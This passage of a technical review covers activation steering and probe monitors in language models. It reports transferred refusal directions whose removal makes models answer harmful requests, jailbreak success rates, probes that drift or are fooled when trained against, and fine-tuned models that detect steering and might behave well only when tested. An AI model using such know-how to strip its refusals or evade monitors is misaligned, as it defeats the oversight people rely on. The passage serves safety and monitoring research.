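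Layer numbers did not transfer from Llama to Qwen. In Llama, the information moved mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 32, but intervening at the same layers in Qwen, which has 36, changed the probabilities in the wrong direction. Llama's range corresponds to a relative depth of about 62% to 88%. In seven models, blocking attention to the reported number within that range of relative depth removed 39% to 71% of the number's influence.

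Of the results here, this one comes closest to passing the test. The band's limits match Llama's layers, so Kawada and Kellis apparently did not fit them to each model. But a band covering a quarter of the network is much easier to match across models than a single layer, and blocking attention is not the same as adding a vector. The useful depth also depended on the tokens involved. The late band mattered more than the early layers when they blocked attention from the answer position alone, but less when they blocked it from every later token.

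Token positions transferred less well between tasks. For systems of linear equations, where later text repeated the proposed answer, intervening at the original position removed only 2.5% of the answer's influence in Llama and 24% in Qwen. A rule such as "edit the token that states the answer" therefore needs to account for the prompt's layout.

### Refusal in models without attention

If two models share a representation, a direction built for one might work in the other without being rebuilt. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this with models that have very different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every token.

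They ran pairs of models on the same prompts and looked for a rotation R that would line up their activations:

h_target ≈ R·h_source, with RᵀR = I

The condition on R means that it preserves lengths and angles, so it can rotate one model's activations but not stretch them to fit the other's. A harmfulness probe trained on the source model and transferred with R reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the target model. On a difficult held-out category of prompts, it scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the target model's own probe. Fitting R on mismatched prompts reduced the transferred probe's score to 0.33.

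They also transferred the refusal direction and removed it from the target model's activations. The target then answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, about as often as when they removed its own refusal direction. Removing a random direction had a much smaller effect. The transfer was weaker for RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of recurrence.

The rotation is a less demanding test than it sounds, because some rotation can turn any one direction onto any other. If the fitting prompts differ mainly in harmfulness, the best rotation will tend to align the two harmfulness directions. The result on the held-out category is therefore more persuasive than the perfect scores, since it shows that the alignment extends to a kind of harmful request not used in the fitting.

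Bosco and Srinivasan estimated a working direction from a different place in each architecture. In a transformer they used the attention output, and in Falcon-Mamba they used the output of the block that updates the running state. Both are a layer's new output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Directions estimated from the residual stream itself led to degenerate text. A good direction worked about equally well whether they added it to the attention output or to the residual stream.

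The failure of the residual stream as a source is surprising, because the paper starts from earlier findings that a residual-stream direction controls refusal in transformers. The failure may depend on the layers and strengths used. To apply the method to a new model, the user follows the same procedure but has to find the readout site, select the layers and calibrate the strength again. The paper reports that copying one model's values to another failed.

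### Three methods on many models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for tuning interventions for each model. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a handful of models.

Two of the methods are meant to compress worked examples into a vector. Researchers run a model on a prompt with pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", then use its activations to make the model produce opposites on a new prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which researchers add to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, which replaces the activation in the new prompt.

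The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy that five worked examples produce:

| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
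| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All of these figures use the best layer for each model and task, so a badly transferred layer can't explain the failures. Searching over the strength and the number of heads helped a lot, but part of that gain is probably luck, because the search covers 2,048 settings (eight strengths, eight head counts and 32 layers) and Da Silva and colleagues scored each one on only 50 word pairs.

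The number of heads needed to build a working vector can differ greatly between models. On capital cities, GPT-J, which the original study examined closely, came near its best accuracy with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B-v0.3 needed at least 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector worked at all. Someone who tuned the number of heads on GPT-J and reused it on Mistral would have wrongly concluded that the method fails there.

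Da Silva and colleagues also report that the best layer varied widely across models and tasks. They take task vectors' high peak scores and low averages across layers as a sign that the choice of layer matters a lot. These results don't yet rule out choosing the layer by its relative depth in the model. If a vector worked perfectly in a third of the layers and failed in the rest, its average would be only a third of its peak, but any rule that picked a layer in the right third would succeed. Testing such a rule would require scoring the same relative depth on all the models.

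Task vectors may work better in larger models. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The researchers found no architectural feature, such as the number of layers or heads, that explained why task vectors worked in some models and not others.

### A setting that changes with the dataset

The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. It uses the logit lens to get a next-word prediction from an earlier layer, compares this with the final layer's prediction, and favours words whose probability rose between the two layers. The user chooses the range of layers from which DoLa picks the earlier one.

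Da Silva and colleagues compared several ranges on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, where a model has to prefer a factually correct continuation of a news text. The table gives accuracy on FACTOR for five of their ten models, depending on which dataset supplied the range:

| Model | Best range on TruthfulQA | Best range on FACTOR | FACTOR accuracy, TruthfulQA's range | FACTOR accuracy, its own range | Without DoLa |
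|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 50–100% | 0–50% | 53.7% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 25–75% | 0–50% | 60.5% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75–100% | 0–25% | 71.2% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 50–75% | 0–25% | 70.6% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0–25% | 50–75% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 84.8% |

Using the range tuned on one dataset for the other lowered performance by 7 to 11 points in four of the five models. On Llama 7B, it turned a four-point improvement into a five-point loss. This is a clear reason not to reuse a tuned setting, even within the same model.

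However, it is poor evidence about where useful interventions belong. In three of the five models, DoLa lowered accuracy on FACTOR even with its best range. The early ranges probably scored best because they change the model's predictions least. If an early layer gives every word nearly the same probability, dividing by that probability leaves the final prediction almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA, scores for the different ranges were often within a point or two of each other, so the choice of range may have been close to arbitrary.

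Some of DoLa's original improvement came from how answers were scored. The first study added up scores that favoured longer answers, and on TruthfulQA the correct answer is often the longest. With corrected scoring, DoLa raised one measure of truthfulness for Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, instead of to 0.64. A result can therefore fail to carry over to another model because the original improvement was overstated.

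### Eighteen layers in Gemma and none in Llama

Kawada and Kellis ran the same layer sweep on two models and got opposite results. They studied quick checks on a proposed answer. In the example above, checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137, because the correct answer also ends in 7. They found a direction that separates proposals that pass such a check from those that fail, and then steered along it.

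A layer qualified if steering from one extreme to the other shifted the log-probability margin between the proposed and the correct answer by at least 1.0, and by at least three times as much as a random direction did. In Gemma-4-E4B, 18 layers in the upper two fifths of the network qualified, but none did in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest shift was 4.102 in Gemma and 0.186 in Llama. Steering also raised the share of proposals that Gemma accepted in its generated answers from 37% to 53%, but hardly changed Llama's share.

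Both models represented whether a proposal passed the check. A linear readout of this scored 0.840 in Llama and 0.752 in Gemma, compared with about 0.47 for shuffled labels. Llama represented the distinction at least as clearly as Gemma but did not appear to use it when producing its answer.

This result is evidence against a single depth that works for every model, but tuning the layer for each model may not be enough either. If Llama's answer doesn't depend on this direction at any layer, a more careful search for the right layer would not help, although another direction might still work.

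The difference between the models may have been predictable from their behaviour without steering. With the model's prior preference for each proposal held equal, Gemma was more likely to accept proposals that passed the check, while Llama showed no such effect. This suggests a possible rule of checking whether a new model's behaviour already depends on the property to be steered before searching for a layer. Two models are too few to establish the rule, but testing it on many more would take little effort.

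### Where the two views part

People who expect findings to transfer and people who tune every model often disagree about what should stay the same across models. It could be relative depth or a functional stage, such as the point where a model passes information to the answer position. The 79% and 81% in Llama and Qwen fit both ideas, because the stage came at the same relative depth in the two models. To test which idea is right, researchers would need to find models in which the stage comes at clearly different relative depths, then steer each one both at a fixed relative depth and at the stage.

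A rule based on stages also needs a measurement that means the same thing in every model, and the logit lens may not provide one. Da Silva and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, unlike in the other models they examined, the logit lens gave the top word a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. A rule based on where that probability first becomes high would therefore select a layer near the start of Gemma 2 9B.

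The views also differ on whether a rule should suit the average input or each input. Gadgil and colleagues trained a network to predict a layer for each prompt, using each model's own best layers as training data. Training a predictor on one model and testing it on another would show whether the differences between prompts hold across models.

The disagreement is easiest to resolve for representations and locations, because both sides can be right. Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest that models can share a refusal direction, up to a rotation, but need different readout sites and strengths. The contrast between Gemma and Llama also suggests that two models can represent the same distinction even if it affects the answers of only one. Finding a familiar direction in a new model is therefore a good reason to try steering with it, but the old layer and strength may not work.

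### Larger and different models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest steered models have about 70 billion. Experiments on commercial models, such as the probe experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tested monitoring, so they do not show which layers are best to steer.

All 36 models in *Steering off Course* are dense, so every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many MLPs. Adding a vector could change which MLPs the router picks, so a slightly stronger edit might suddenly have a much larger effect. Tests on dense models can't detect this problem, and a depth or strength that is safe in them may not be safe in a mixture-of-experts model.

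There is also little evidence about long reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and Africa included QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, but tested whether it could detect a vector, not how long an edit influenced its reasoning. Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in only one reasoning model. A useful next experiment would choose a few relative depths and token schedules on dense models, then apply them unchanged to open mixture-of-experts and reasoning models. It would also run a small search on each new model to compare against the transferred settings.

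## What placement and timing mean for oversight in deployment

A live system imposes constraints that most experiments leave out. It has no answer labels to guide the choice of layer or strength. Users are waiting, which limits how much of an answer the system can hold back. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so false alarms must be very rare. With a million harmless exchanges a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 interruptions a day. Developers update their models often, and each update can change the activations. The tools need access to those activations, which customers and outside auditors usually lack. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) found that steering is sensitive to changed inputs, which can also move the automatically selected layer by up to 17 positions.

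### Steering compared with safety training

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared steering with ordinary safety training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They built every safeguard from the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The safety training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's weights so that it prefers the safe answer in each pair. Two steering methods added a fixed vector, which was a difference in means in one and the weights of a probe in the other. A third, flow steering, used a small neural network trained to move activations from unsafe answers towards those from safe ones.

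To choose the layers, they tried four depths in each model, at about 50%, 65%, 77% and 90% of the network, with the strength fixed in advance. They tested each depth on 64 harmful requests combined with refusal suppression, a jailbreak that tells the model to avoid the usual refusal phrases. They used the layer with the lowest attack success rate in all the main tests. A developer could easily run such a sweep, but it is imprecise. At an attack success rate of 35%, the standard error on 64 requests is 6 percentage points, so the sweep can rule out a very bad layer but can't reliably rank similar ones.

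Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions that had no safety purpose, and reapplied the same steering settings. The table shows averages over the three models before and after fine-tuning. The role-play attack is a request that the model answer as an amoral character.

| Safeguard | Role-play attack succeeds | Refusal suppression succeeds | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
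| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Difference in means | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe weights | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

On average, DPO gave the best protection both before and after the update, although its protection also fell the most. Results varied widely between models. With DPO, the role-play attack succeeded 2.9% of the time on the updated Llama model and 86.9% of the time on the updated Qwen-14B. Flow steering's high average over-refusal comes mostly from Qwen-1.5B, where the method also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.6% to 43.2%.

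Flow steering did better than DPO when safety data were scarce. With 200 carefully filtered pairs on Qwen-1.5B, refusal suppression succeeded 27.4% of the time against flow steering and 33.5% against DPO. DPO did slightly better with 1,000 pairs, and with all 5,406 it cut the success rate to 0.3%, compared with 25.6% for flow steering.

The two fixed vectors had almost no effect, but that is weak evidence against steering in general. Guan and colleagues built them from the last token of complete answers, which worked poorly as a source in Ye and colleagues' experiments. They also scaled the vectors to length 1 and added them at a strength of 1, while Jalal-Kamali used strengths of up to 12 on a larger Llama model.

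### Settings that made attacks easier

After fixing their settings, Guan and colleagues ran a wider sweep with 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Adding the difference-in-means vector at layer 16, the middle of Llama's network, raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 45.6% at the planned strength and to 61.8% at four times that strength. Over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%, so the vector evidently pushed the model towards compliance. They did not test the reversed vector.

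Flow steering was also sensitive to layer and strength. These are the attack success rates in four of the positions they tested:

| Model and layer | No steering | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 39.6% | 30.6% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 38.5% | 36.8% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, layer 24 | 32.0% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 48.0% |
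| Qwen2.5-14B, layer 31 | 32.0% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 21.8% | 17.2% |

In Qwen-14B, moving the edit by seven layers made it help attackers instead of guarding against them, and raising the strength widened the gap between the two placements. In Llama, editing at layer 8 worked better than at layer 16 at moderate strengths but was harmful at the highest strength.

The original calibration could not have selected layer 8 because its search started halfway through the network. Guan and colleagues retrained flow steering at layer 8 on the full data and repeated the fine-tuning test. Before fine-tuning, the role-play attack succeeded 7.7% of the time with steering at layer 8 and 15.3% with steering at layer 16. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 71.2% of the time with layer 8 and 9.9% with layer 16. The attack succeeded 39.3% of the time on the fine-tuned Llama model with no safeguard, so keeping the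 old intervention at layer 8 was much worse than removing it.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the experiment needs repeating. One possible explanation is that an edit at layer 8 passes through more layers that fine-tuning has changed. Two layers are too few to test that idea, but the results show that the best setting before an update can be dangerous afterwards.

### The running cost of reading and changing activations

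Steering and probes both require little computation. Adding a vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 4,000 additions per token. Flow steering requires more because it runs a three-layer network three times per token, which by a rough count adds 2% to the model's computation. A probe needs little more than a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

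Guan and colleagues compared probes at layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B with text monitors, which are separate models that read the conversation. Their rolling probe, which takes the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens, needed about 4.5 million operations per exchange. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, needed 3.4 trillion. Qwen3Guard was more accurate on complete answers, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.971. While the model was still writing, Qwen3Guard caught more harmful answers than the probe (94.8% against 91.3%) but also raised alarms on more safe ones (5.8% against 1.7%). Its first alarm typically came 3% of the way through a harmful answer, compared with 14% for the probe.

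The experiment also shows how hard it is to set a threshold with little data. On complete answers, Guan and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rolling probe's actual rate was 6.8%. They set the threshold on only 51 safe conversations, so a single false alarm would be a rate of about 2%.

The probe's compute advantage depends on access to the activations of the model that writes the answer. Someone without that access can feed the finished text through a second model and probe that one, but this requires a full run of the second model. This approach was also less accurate on answers from a small Qwen3 reasoning model, where the rolling probe's AUROC fell to 0.887, while a fine-tuned text monitor scored 0.955.

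### Escalating to a stronger classifier

A system can combine a probe's low cost with a text classifier's accuracy. In the production design of Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

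If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mild alarm from the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in shadow deployment, meaning it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's threshold could therefore be loose, with about 110 escalations for every refusal. The table compares the design with its predecessors:

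| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses less compute than the previous two-stage system, by a factor of about eight. The gain in robustness is less certain because the new system's vulnerability rate is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the true rate could be several times higher. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

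### Why a misplaced probe fails differently

A probe at a poor layer can miss dangerous exchanges or flag harmless ones, but it doesn't change the model's answers, and escalating flagged exchanges for further review limits the harm from false alarms. A misplaced steering vector changes every answer it is applied to, including answers to harmless requests, and can make the model less safe than it was without steering.

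Probe errors also take less work to find before deployment than steering errors. One run over a set of labelled conversations provides the activations at every layer, so a developer can compare all the layers without generating new text. To test steering, the developer must generate new answers for each setting and have a person or model judge them. In live use, however, a probe can fail unnoticed, because a harmful exchange it misses looks like a harmless one in the logs.

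Guan and colleagues found that blocking flagged answers worked better than regenerating them with stronger flow steering, which was unreliable and sometimes increased the attack success rate. With DPO on the updated Qwen-14B, blocking cut the average attack success rate from 50.0% to 4.2% and raised over-refusal from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers safely worked equally well.

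These results don't show that a probe still works after the model it reads is updated. The probe read a separate Qwen2.5-32B model that had not been fine-tuned, and it scored each answer only after the updated model had finished writing it. Blocking answers this way also means holding back the whole answer until it is scored, which would be too slow for many services.

### Probes and thresholds after an update

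Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes directly on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, covering four properties, six layers and twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning with small adapters. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and 8% for probes related to refusal.

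New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there but its direction had changed. Fine-tuning damaged probes at most depths, so moving a probe to a different layer is not a reliable fix. Realignment worked better. It uses unlabelled text to map the new activations back onto the old ones, and it repaired all 111 damaged cases in which Duan tried it.

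Another option is to build a probe that depends less on exact directions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) does this with anchored probes, which compare an activation with a set of reference examples. After Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned on refusals, standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points, while the better of the anchored designs lost fewer than 5 on average.

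A probe can become unusable even if its AUROC doesn't change. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their mean, so that 1% trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3, about 15% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm. AUROC stays the same because harmful prompts still outscore harmless ones by the same margin.

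Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this size in practice. They kept a probe and its 1% threshold fixed across 16 public model updates, which gave 18 test cases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 cases.

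To correct the false-alarm rate, a developer only has to score a saved set of harmless prompts with the updated model and pick a new threshold. In nine of the cases, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. Realignment alone was much less reliable. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate remained too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case tested. Developers therefore need to check the ranking and the threshold separately, and they need labelled harmful prompts to measure how many attacks the new threshold still catches.

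### Models that can detect steering

Researchers also use steering inside safety tests, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. This assumes that the model can't detect the change to its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that fine-tuning can break that assumption. Their best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. It produced no false positives in 125 trials without steering, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

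Changing the timing of the edit did not hide it, as Gemma-2-9B detected it 88% of the time at the first prompt token, 93% at a middle one and 84% at the last. Detection depended more on the edit's strength, rising from zero at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. It also depended on direction. The model detected most vectors that resembled the difference-in-means vectors from its training, but only 1% of those built from the main direction of variation.

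Detecting an edit did not help the models resist it. After the training, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often, partly because strong steering had made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues found that models without this training occasionally recovered. The training also weakened safety, raising the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-32B complied with from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

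Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model won't notice steering. A model that noticed it could behave well only during the test, although Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not show any model doing this. Models that had not been trained to detect steering rarely reported it. A sensible precaution is to repeat the evaluation without steering and with a vector built differently. If the results disagree, the evaluator should not treat the steered run as representative of normal behaviour.

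### Training against a probe

A developer might also use a probe's score as a training signal, so that the model learns to avoid whatever the probe detects. The obvious danger is that the model learns to fool the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with a loss of the following form, where z_t is a token's harmfulness score and the second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts:

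loss = average of max(0, 1 + z_t) + β·KL

The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or less. With a frozen probe, it reached zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations of harmful and harmless text had both shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, much like the threshold drift that Shire and Kim measured. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially.

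The same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on the honesty benchmark MASK from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes. The harmfulness training probed only layer 19 of 32, while the honesty training probed layers 20 to 35 of 40. The main results don't compare these choices with other layers, so they provide little evidence about which layers work best for such training.

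The method shares a weakness with circuit breakers, because its loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. In the harmfulness experiments, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. The models often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request, in one case answering a question about bombs with a recipe. The honesty training had no such effect, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

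Linear probes fitted from scratch after training could still detect both properties. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99. These tests mostly used existing labelled text, not answers the trained models had written. The models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but that doesn't guarantee that a probe would catch them giving a harmful answer of their own. On MASK itself, a new honesty probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72, although the figure before training was only 0.73. It therefore seems wise to keep at least one probe and its data out of training, for use only in audits.

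### A calibration procedure for a new or updated model

These findings suggest the following procedure. Experiments support most of the steps individually, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the suggested numbers are judgement calls.

1. Sweep coarse depths. Try five or six layers between about 20% and 90% of the way through the network. The broad bands in earlier sweeps support wide spacing, and the discovery of layer 8 in Llama supports starting well before the middle. For probes, record every layer, since this costs almost nothing extra.

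2. Include simple baselines. Compare the chosen setting with no intervention, with a plain instruction in the prompt and with randomly chosen middle layers that get the same number of test runs. Several layer selectors barely beat random layers, and Zhu and Zhu found that prompting worked well for some behaviours.

3. Tune strength and position together. Test each layer at several strengths, including negative ones, and with at least two token schedules, such as the last prompt token alone and every generated token. The measurements of Gao and colleagues and the flow-steering sweep both show that a safe strength in one position can be harmful in another. Five layers, four strengths and two schedules make 40 settings, or 4,000 answers with 100 prompts each. Rerunning the best three on new prompts guards against a lucky winner.

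4. Set a probe's threshold on plenty of harmless traffic. With 10,000 exchanges, the standard error on a 1% false-alarm rate is 0.1 percentage points. The 51 conversations in the experiment by Guan and colleagues show what happens with too few.

5. Test on shifted data and long outputs. For probes, the evidence for this step is strong, because short training examples led to failures on long prompts and unfamiliar conversations. For steering it is mostly judgement, as few studies have measured side effects beyond short answers. The test set should also contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, or over-refusal will go unnoticed.

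6. Fix the setting before the final test. Use prompts that played no part in the earlier steps, and don't change the layer after seeing the result. The hacking experiment supports this, since its apparent gain at layer 21 shrank as the number of seeds grew. Adding attackers who know about the safeguard is a matter of judgement here, but Guan and colleagues name the lack of such attacks as a limitation of their own tests.

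7. Repeat after every update. Start with the cheapest check, which is to rescore the stored harmless prompts and reset the probe's threshold. Then test the probe on labelled examples, and realign or retrain it if its ranking has worsened. After fine-tuning, switch off any steering vector until it has passed a new test against the updated model without steering. The evidence for rechecking is strong for both tools. The order of the checks and the rule of switching steering off first are judgement, based largely on the single case in which an old setting nearly doubled the success of an attack.
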